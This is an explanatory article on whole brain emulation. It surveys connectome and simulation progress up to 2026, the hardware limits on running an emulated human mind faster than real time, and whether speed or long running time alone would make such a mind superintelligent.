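# Could a sped-up or long-running emulated human mind become superintelligent, and what would remain unknown about it?

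## What is an emulated human mind, and what would make it superintelligent?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of reproducing a particular brain in a computer. It would require scanning the brain in enough detail, and understanding its cells well enough, to build a model that behaves as the brain would have. If the brain belonged to a person, any mind the model produces is an emulated human mind. Nobody has made one, and nobody has emulated a mouse either. In March 2026, a company claimed to have "uploaded" a fruit fly, but most neuroscientists who commented rejected the claim.

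The idea interests people outside neuroscience because a computer model doesn't have to run at the same speed as the tissue it copies. An emulated mind might run a thousand times faster than a living brain, or keep running for thousands of years, and some writers count that as a form of superintelligence. Whether they are right depends partly on what an emulation is, which is narrower than the popular word "uploading" suggests, and partly on which definition of superintelligence they use.

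### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that gather electrical input from other cells. When a neuron's total input passes a threshold, it sends a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Such lasting change, called plasticity, is how a brain learns. Slower chemical signals, including hormones and neuromodulators such as dopamine, change how whole populations of neurons respond.

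A connectome is a wiring diagram of all these connections. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or the neurons' own electrical properties (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

### How researchers would make an emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, divides the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model that fits both.

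Neural activity has to be recorded while the animal is alive. Researchers can insert electrodes, which detect individual spikes from hundreds or a few thousand neurons. They can also make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope, which covers far more neurons but is usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. Modellers use the recordings to help set values that can't be determined from the wiring alone, such as how readily each neuron fires, and to check the finished model.

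Mapping happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells well but reveals little of their chemistry, so some laboratories are turning to expansion microscopy. This method swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it keeps molecular labels in place.

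Neuron models can be simple or detailed. A "leaky integrate-and-fire" model tracks little more than a single voltage, which rises with input, leaks away over time, and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track the channels through which charged particles cross its membrane. Modellers test the resulting model against recordings they did not use to build it, and ideally also in a simulated body, where its outputs move the limbs and the movement changes its sensory input.

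For a human, this plan would lack recordings of most neurons' activity. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain will stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because of physical limits, whereas slicing and imaging a dead brain is only slow and expensive. They propose to learn in small animals how structure predicts function, then apply the rule to larger brains. A human emulation built this way would therefore use inferred values for almost all of its neurons, and nobody could check most of those values against the original person.

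### Simulation and emulation

The usual definitions come from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). They borrowed the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means making one machine do the work of another by reproducing its low-level operations. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the system's internal causes at some suitable level of description, and the outward results follow from those causes.

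They also define the difference mathematically. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, with x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has state X(t) and rules F and G. The second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

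Brain emulations probably cannot meet this standard strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with a tiny initial difference will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains are noisy anyway. If the model's errors are smaller than that noise, the model will still behave in ways the original might have. By this looser standard, an emulation could make different choices from the original person and still count as a success.

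Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model might convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none.

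"Uploading" can also refer to several different achievements, which Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish. A brain emulation models the states and workings of a brain in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind", a phrase that seems to cover conscious experience. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A model could reproduce a generic human brain without preserving any particular person's memories, and some philosophers think a model could match a person's behaviour in every respect without feeling anything.

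It is unsettled how much biological detail an emulation needs. It might have to include synapses, cell types, single molecules, hormones and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, but note that a model can meet the minimum requirements for an emulation and still be inaccurate.

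Sandberg and Bostrom also hypothesize that builders would not need to understand how a brain produces thought. Builders would need only a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If so, the first people to run an emulated mind may have no idea how to make it cleverer, but they could immediately run it faster, leave it running, or copy it.

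### Where the work stands at the end of 2026

Mapping has advanced furthest. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Unlike an earlier, widely used map of a female fly's brain, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The table compares this with progress in other animals, mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues reported it in September 2025.

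| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of synapses | Widest recording of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 302 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About half of the nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, correction under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
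| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, mostly uncorrected | Tiny regions, in hospital patients |

The last column makes the field look more advanced than it is. The recordings that cover the most neurons usually take between one and thirty readings a second, which is too slow to follow spikes. They last for minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped. By September 2025, no laboratory had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved, not even in the worm, which has only 302. It is also very rare to have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal, although Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines them for one zebrafish larva.

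Reconstructing a human brain would also be very expensive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and the real figure would probably be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's. The raw images alone would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. The human sample in the table is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

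No one has emulated a mammal's brain. Researchers have built detailed models of pieces of mouse cortex, one with about 230,000 neurons, and have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computers. The larger networks test the hardware. They are simulations rather than emulations because they use simplified neurons and wiring that wasn't copied from an actual person's brain.

### The virtual fly

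The most publicised claim of an emulation came from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. On 8 March 2026, its chief executive, Andregg, called the company's virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He credited it with "91% behavior accuracy" but did not define the figure. A video showed the fly walking across sand, stopping to clean itself, and eating banana.

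Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained two days later that the company's engineers had joined existing parts. Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and colleagues had published the brain model in 2024. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons wired according to the female connectome. Every neuron has the same properties, and each connection's strength is its number of synapses, with a plus or minus sign, times one constant that the modellers found by trial and error. The body was a physics model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate some sensory neurons, the brain model runs, the software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and ready-made controllers turn those readings into movement.

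The brain model supplies something like "forward" or "left", and those controllers, which can already produce a walking gait, move the six legs. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that job, and Eon's model has none of them. The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon Systems had already conceded that the visual activity was "somewhat decorative", that its engineers chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and that learning and hormonal change were largely missing.

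Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team responded with a demonstration called *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the connecting layers by trial and reward until the fly walked. They argued that a virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that the model controlling it reproduces a fly's brain. The reviewers for the journal *eLife* accepted this warning but found the experiment limited. The team had not compared the worm's connectome with a scrambled or random network, and because a worm's crawling is also rhythmic, its circuits might be contributing something useful to the walk.

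The comparison with Eon is also inexact. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says Eon uses the same kind of training to join its parts, but Eon's own account mentions only links set by hand and walking controllers trained to imitate real flies. Eon has released no paper or code, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Shiu told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

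The 2024 fly brain model used wiring and very crude neurons to predict which cells respond to the taste of sugar and which pathways lead to feeding and grooming, so wiring must carry a good deal of information about function. It is doubtful how far this extends to people. Mineault notes that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, while in the mammalian cortex much of the function comes from learning. He was writing in September 2026, after the male fly connectome had led to a new round of virtual flies playing video games, and he concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

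Estimates of when a human emulation might arrive differ widely. In *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 survey, the median neuroscientist gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of a human by 2075. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation whose staff include a co-author of the survey, put full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one "likely a few decades away". The institute, which is closer to the work, therefore expects a full fly emulation well before the median surveyed neuroscientist expects a worm. Some of that gap may come from different ideas of what counts as an emulation, since neither source set a test that one must pass.

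### What "superintelligence" means here

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Even a very strong chess program doesn't qualify, because it is good at only one thing.

He distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, and his standard example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised to far outperform any existing mind or institution. Thousands of copies of one emulated person might qualify as a group, but a single emulated mind would have to qualify through speed or quality. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that humans cannot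 do in practice, however long they take.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a similar distinction in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. He called a human-level mind running fast "weak superhumanity" and a mind that is more than a fast human "strong superhumanity". He expected even the weak kind to outwit slower-thinking people who tried to confine it. But he thought the difference between the two was profound, and illustrated it with the example of a sped-up dog.

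Whether running faster is enough therefore depends on whether superintelligence is measured by how much work a mind does in a given time or by which problems it could ever solve. The speed-up of an emulation is the number of seconds of brain activity the computer simulates in one second of outside time. At a speed-up of 1,000, one outside day contains 1,000 days, or nearly three years, of subjective time, which is time measured by the emulated brain's own activity. Such a mind would get more done per outside day than any living person at almost any task that consists of thinking, but the speed-up would let it solve additional problems only where the obstacle was a shortage of time.

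Running an emulated mind for longer is different from running it faster. An emulation that ran at normal human speed for a thousand years would not be a speed superintelligence, because it would think no faster than a human. It could become superintelligent only through learning, which would require that its memory keep taking in new material and that what it learned make it more than a very well-read human. An emulation with fixed synapses, like the current fly emulation, would learn nothing lasting however long it ran.

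Neither measure covers what such a mind would be like, to others or to itself. Human brains sleep, tire, age and feel pain, and a faithful copy might inherit the need for sleep along with the memories. It might lose its sanity or its interest in the work over a span longer than any human has lived. It might also be conscious, in which case the speed-up would apply to any suffering too.

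## How fast could an emulated brain run?

The case for very high speeds starts with how slow neurons are. Each spike lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and most fire only a few times. The transistors in an ordinary processor switch billions of times a second. Signals also travel slowly in the brain. In *Scales*, a chapter of his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light. Electronic signals are therefore between one million and 300 million times faster.

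Hanson then considers how long a computer would need to compute whether a neuron should fire. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. If a program could do the computation for one neuron in 10,000 of those cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks speed-ups of at least a million are feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

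This figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast. It assumes that every neuron has its own processor, built from the fastest circuits known, and that no processor ever waits for data. Real machines meet none of these conditions. At two billion cycles a second, an ordinary speed for a processor, 10,000 cycles take five microseconds, and the speed-up drops from a million to 4,000. Neurons also have to share processors. When a Japanese supercomputer, the K computer, ran a model of the human cerebellum, each of its processor cores simulated about 100,000 neurons. Processing them in turn at 10,000 cycles each would make the model about 25 times slower than real time, but the actual run was 578 times slower.

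### How much computing a brain needs

The more detailed the emulation, the more arithmetic each neuron requires and the fewer neurons one processor can serve. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much arithmetic a human brain would require at eleven levels of detail. *Brain performance in FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2015), a collection of published estimates, reports that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought three of these levels the most plausible. The table gives the estimates for those three, in floating-point operations (single sums or multiplications) per second of brain activity. The last column is calculated by simple division.

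| What the model tracks | Operations for one second of brain activity | Memory, in terabytes | Time needed at 10^18 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and the strengths of connections | 10^18 | 8,000 | 1 second |
| Voltages and ion channels in small compartments of every cell | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Concentrations of about 100 chemicals in every compartment | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 116 days |

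Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate in the bottom row, for example, is the product of four assumed numbers: 10^16 compartments, 100 chemicals in each, 1,000 operations per chemical at every step, and 10,000 steps a second. This gives 10^25 operations a second. They called their figures "quite debatable", and any of the four could be off by a factor of ten or more.

Running an emulation faster requires proportionally more computing power. A computer that could run the spiking model a thousand times faster than real time would run the compartment model ten times slower than real time, and the chemical model 10,000 times slower. Since we don't know which level of detail an emulation needs, we can't predict how fast it would run on a given computer, even to within a factor of a million.

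Simpler mathematical models of neurons might reduce the computation an emulation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels produce a spike, take about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of a single-compartment neuron. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and reproduces at least as many of the firing patterns on his checklist. An emulation could use such a model only if the biophysics it omits has no effect on when neurons fire, which experiments would have to establish.

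Some published estimates are far lower. AI Impacts found figures from 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, gave an estimate near the low end. He compared AI systems with parts of the brain that do similar narrow tasks and put the brain's basic capacity below 10^15 operations a second. But he was estimating how much computing it would take to do the brain's work by whatever method succeeds. An emulation has to reproduce how the brain's own parts do that work, so his figure gives little reason to expect a cheap or fast emulation.

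### What supercomputers have run

The table gives the speeds of some of the largest runs. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and a GPU is a graphics processor.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Seconds of computing per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's network, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
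| Digital Brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | At most 32 |
| CerebroSim, September 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in a very regular arrangement, which makes it the easiest large part to divide among computers. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) divided a model cerebellum into square tiles that exchanged spikes only with neighbouring tiles. The model reproduced the firing patterns behind a simple eye-movement reflex. It could not be used to study learning, because its synapses could not change and simulating one minute of activity would have taken almost ten hours.

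*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, a simulation of the whole human brain. Its wiring is based on scans of the team leader's brain, which show how strongly small blocks of tissue are linked but not which neuron connects to which. The simulation ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about seven times a second on average, and almost 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Lu and colleagues say they left out learning, the delays between neurons, and most of the synapses, since they allowed at most about 1,000 per neuron where a human neuron can have 10,000. Adding these would make the simulation slower on the same machine.

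The mouse cortex model has far fewer neurons, but each is a branching tree of several hundred compartments. GeekWire (2025) reported that one second of simulated activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, said much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thought Fugaku could hold a monkey's whole brain at similar detail, but warned that a model that size could run and still be incomplete or wrong. The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulators.

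The simulation in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has the most synapses of the recent runs. *CerebroSim* reports that the computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds as the model and the machine grew together. It does not report how many seconds of brain activity that covered, so we can't calculate the slowdown relative to real time. The model's neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, and its synapses have fixed strengths drawn at random.

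These runs are tests of scale, not emulations, so they can save memory in ways an emulation could not. CerebroSim can recreate a synapse from a random-number formula whenever it is needed to process a spike, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a smaller test. Izhikevich had also generated synapses on demand in 2005, and Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that this made his model ill suited to emulation. A person's synapses hold their memories, so a computer emulating that person would have to store every synapse and update the stored synapses as the emulated mind learned.

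### Small circuits that run faster than life

Simulations of smaller networks already run faster than real time. The standard test is a model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 80,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, trace how simulations of this model have sped up. When it appeared in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Simulations reached real time in 2019. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* describes an IBM prototype that ran the model four times faster than real time by 2022. The fastest simulation in Senk and colleagues' comparison ran 20 times faster than real time. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, achieved this with 35 linked boards of chips whose circuits can be rewired for a particular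 task.

Analogue chips are much faster because each neuron is a small electrical circuit whose voltage follows the same equation as a cell membrane's, so the chip does not have to calculate it step by step. All the circuits run at once. On BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, they run about 1,000 times faster than living neurons. A scaled-down version of the cortical circuit ran at 10,000 times life speed on its predecessor, BrainScaleS-1, whose chips exchange spikes across a single silicon wafer (Senk et al.).

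Existing hardware achieves a thousandfold speed-up, but only for very small networks. One BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 168 million chips. The hard part would be passing signals between them quickly enough.

### The delay between machines

If a spike takes d seconds to reach its target in a biological brain, an emulation running S times faster must deliver it within d/S seconds. If the computer's network takes L seconds to carry a message, S can be at most d/L.

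On LineShine, one hop between nodes takes 1.07 microseconds. Because delays between neighbouring neurons are short, a model may have to exchange messages between nodes every 0.1 to 1 millisecond of simulated time. If each exchange takes one microsecond, the emulation can run at most 100 times faster than real time with 0.1-millisecond intervals, or 1,000 times faster with 1-millisecond intervals. Faster processors would not raise either limit, because both are set by the time spent waiting for messages.

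Communication delays between chips can already limit how fast BrainScaleS-2 runs. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports that a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel from one chip to another. At a speed-up of 1,000, that is about a millisecond of simulated time. Ilmberger and Schemmel consider this acceptable for many networks, since a neuron's voltage typically takes around ten times as long to respond. Where the delay is too long, they propose running the neurons more slowly.

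Adding machines does not help either. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, divided running time into time spent on neurons, which shrinks as more processors share the work, and time spent exchanging spikes, which does not shrink and can grow. With ordinary computers and networks of several thousand neurons, they found it difficult to exceed ten times real-time speed. Yamaura and colleagues had the same problem with a much larger simulation on the K computer. When they roughly doubled both the size of the cerebellum model and the number of nodes (to 82,944), the time spent on neurons and synapses hardly changed, but communication time rose from 48 to 202 seconds per simulated second.

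A careful layout can loosen the limit. Many of the brain's connections are long and slow, and a message that isn't due for 20 milliseconds of brain time can take a slow route. CerebroSim uses this slack to send spikes ahead of time while the processors are busy with other work. Designers could keep most neighbouring neurons on the same machine and use the network mainly for long connections, but the cortex is a continuous sheet, so dividing it between machines will always separate some neighbours.

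At a speed-up of a million, the length of the wires becomes the obstacle. A one-millisecond delay in the brain shrinks to a billionth of a second in the computer, and in that time a signal at half the speed of light covers 15 centimetres, about the length of a human brain. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds allows only 1.5 centimetres. Similarly, the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second. A million times that is 120,000 kilometres a second, and signals cross a circuit board at 150,000, so the computer's paths could be at most a quarter longer than the brain's. Hanson's own estimate likewise assumes an emulated brain the size of a human one, and allows a higher speed if the hardware is smaller.

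In a supercomputer that fills a hall, two simulated brain regions might sit 30 metres apart. If the link between them takes 10 milliseconds in the brain, signal travel time alone would limit the speed-up to 50,000 times, before counting any delay in switches. Fitting the hardware into the volume of a brain would require building in three dimensions, whereas current chips are essentially flat. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues draw this contrast in *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* (2022) and expect the delay between nodes to be the next limit on simulation speed.

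### Memory, energy and the cost of speed

Memory limits most of today's machines long before wires do. Each spike affects a few thousand synapses, and the processor has to fetch each synapse's data to do just one or two calculations. The data for the receiving neurons are also scattered through memory. Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *CORTEX*, point out that this suits modern processors badly, because manufacturers design them to do more and more arithmetic on each byte they fetch. CerebroSim, for example, sustained 24 million billion operations a second, only about 1% of its nodes' theoretical maximum. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains.

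By a rough calculation, the whole LineShine machine could read the synapses of a simple spiking brain at most about 70 times faster than real time, even with perfect efficiency. The calculation assumes 100 trillion synapses, each active three times a second and taking up eight bytes, the size Sandberg and Bostrom allowed. Running in real time would then require reading about 2.5 million billion bytes a second, and LineShine's fast memory can deliver about 180 million billion. Learning would also require writing changes back to memory.

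Energy is a harder constraint at high speed. Senk and colleagues compare systems by the energy used each time a spike activates a synapse. That energy fell from about 10 millionths of a joule in a 2018 run to 0.05 millionths in the run that reached 20 times real-time speed. At the lower figure, the same 100 trillion synapses would draw about 15 megawatts in real time, against roughly 20 watts for a living brain. Running them 1,000 times faster would take 15 gigawatts, the output of about fifteen large nuclear reactors, and running them a million times faster would take several times the world's average electricity supply.

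Those numbers will fall as hardware improves. But even if engineers matched the brain's efficiency, a million-fold speed-up would raise power use from 20 watts to 20 megawatts, and signal delays would require the hardware to fit into little more than a litre. No known cooling system comes close to removing that much heat from so small a volume. Hanson's estimate therefore depends mostly on his proviso about energy and cooling, and a million-fold speed-up looks out of reach without computing that uses far less energy per operation than the brain.

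Hanson's claim about cost is better supported. He argues that the cost of running an emulation should rise nearly in proportion to its speed, up to what he calls the "top cheap" speed. The brain works in parallel, so an owner can double the speed by buying twice as many processors and giving each half as many neurons. CerebroSim offers some evidence for this. When Feng and colleagues ran the same whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, they kept 94% of the ideal gain in speed. With a model half the size, efficiency dropped to 71% on the largest number of nodes, because sending messages then took longer than the computing done at the same time. So there is a range where cost rises nearly in proportion to speed, but on current machines it seems to end below life speed or not far above it.

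Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the processing but the same memory, since it has the same brain to store. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson estimated from the relative prices of processing and memory that this happens somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. Above that speed, the processing for a thousand subjective years would cost about the same whether they took one calendar year or a thousand, and the faster run would use the memory for a thousandth of the time.

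## What would a faster mind achieve, and what would it have to wait for?

Suppose engineers got past those limits and an emulated mind ran thousands of times faster than a living brain. The best-known account of what would follow is Bostrom's, in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times the speed of a brain, Bostrom wrote, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The argument behind these examples has five steps:

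1. An emulated mind can do any intellectual work the original person could do, in the same amount of subjective time.
2. Faster hardware shortens the outside time that each subjective hour takes, and changes nothing else.
3. At a speed-up of s, the emulated mind therefore does in one outside hour what would take the person s hours.
4. A mind that does centuries of human work in a day greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
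5. By Bostrom's definition, such a mind is superintelligent.

Bostrom's arithmetic is mostly correct. At a speed-up of 10,000, a four-hour afternoon contains 40,000 subjective hours, or about four and a half years counting nights and weekends, which is roughly how long a doctorate takes. A book that takes eight hours to read would take three seconds. At a speed-up of a million, an eight-hour working day contains 913 subjective years. Bostrom also imagines watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, which is somewhat too long, since a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or 75 subjective minutes at a speed-up of 10,000.

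Other estimates have been off by much more. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending the idea of very fast minds, says a superintelligence would experience decades while a single neuron fires. Even at ten million times human speed, a figure the essay uses elsewhere, a one-millisecond spike would last less than three subjective hours.

A much smaller speedup would also give a mind an advantage. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year. He argues that it would outcompete them if their skills and resources were equal.

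Step 4 is the most doubtful. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes that greater speed alone does not increase intelligence. Someone who prefers Bostrom's definition still has to show that speed helps in virtually all domains, but in many of them thinking is only part of the work.

### When only part of the work is thinking

Suppose a project takes an ordinary researcher a time T. A share p of that time goes on thought, including any reading and writing the emulated mind could do inside the computer. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes on events that keep the outside world's pace, such as cells growing or parts arriving. At a speed-up of s, the thinking takes pT/s and the waiting still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall gain:

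gain = T / [(1 − p)T + pT/s] = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Sotala gives a formula of the same form, called Amdahl's law. Computer scientists use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors when only part of the program can be split among them.

| Share of the project that is thought | Gain at a speed-up of 10 | Gain at 1,000 | Gain at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
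| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If a fraction p of a project is thought and the rest is waiting, a faster mind can speed up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). When half the project is waiting, even a mind running a million times faster needs at least half the original time. Raising the mind's speed from 1,000 to a million times normal adds little to the overall speedup unless almost the whole project is thought.

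The figures in the following examples are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer varies. A mathematician who needs five years to find a proof would need about 44 hours if sped up 1,000 times. If human referees then took six months to check it, the whole project would be only about 11 times faster. Writing the proof in a form that a computer can check might remove most of that delay.

A software project that takes a year, 90% of it designing and writing code, would take about 37 days. The emulated programmer would spend nearly all of those days waiting for test users and ordinary computers. Waiting ten minutes for a program to compile and run its tests would feel like a week.

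Suppose a drug trial needs six months for design and analysis, and four and a half years to recruit, treat and follow the patients. An emulated mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would finish the design and analysis in under five hours, but the work with patients would still take four and a half years, so the whole project would be only about 1.1 times faster. Unless someone paused the mind or gave it other work, it would also experience 4,500 subjective years of waiting.

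The formula assumes that a faster mind takes on the same projects as a slower one, but it might choose bigger ones. Sotala cites a 1988 observation by the computer scientist John Gustafson that people with more processors tend to tackle bigger problems, in which the part that can be split among processors grows while the rest stays about the same size. Similarly, an emulated scientist might spend a subjective century analysing one month's data because that century would take so little calendar time. This wouldn't appear in the table as a gain in speed, but it could produce a better analysis if there were that much more to learn from the data.

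### The speed explosion

A fast mind might work on designing faster computers. Chalmers calls the resulting argument the "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff. He also quotes a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so speed would grow without limit within four years.

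Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had artificial intelligence in mind, but their argument would also apply to emulated engineers. The argument doesn't depend on any increase in intelligence. Chalmers notes that a speed explosion could happen without machines designing ever more intelligent machines (an intelligence explosion).

But the argument assumes that the whole design cycle is thinking time. Suppose that building the chips takes up one of the first two years, and still takes a year in each later cycle however fast the designers think. Ten doublings, enough for a thousandfold speed-up, would then take 12 years instead of just under four. Each later doubling would take slightly more than a year, so speed would keep growing quickly but never become infinite. Sotala makes the same point in general terms, saying that the cycle can keep shortening until it meets a bottleneck such as the time needed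 to build the computers.

Chalmers accepts that physical law would eventually stop the process, but he thinks speed might still far exceed the human level. He also reports that Yudkowsky has since marked the 1996 essay obsolete and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends. Signal delays between processors would also limit an emulation's speed.

### Knowledge that needs experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks this kind of waiting is a large part of science. His post *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, is named for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly was responding in part to an essay on the singularity, which said that even humans could probably solve certain hard problems if they had hundreds of years to think. A sped-up emulation would have that much time, but Kelly argues that it wouldn't be enough.

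Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that the scientists who succeed are sometimes the most persistent ones, who repeat an experiment until it works. A fast mind might be as persistent as anyone, but each repeat would take as long as before.

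Kelly was writing about machines smarter than people, and he accepted that they would accelerate science and ask questions no human would ask. His objection is harder to answer for a mind that is only faster, because we can't assume it would see what smarter scientists would see.

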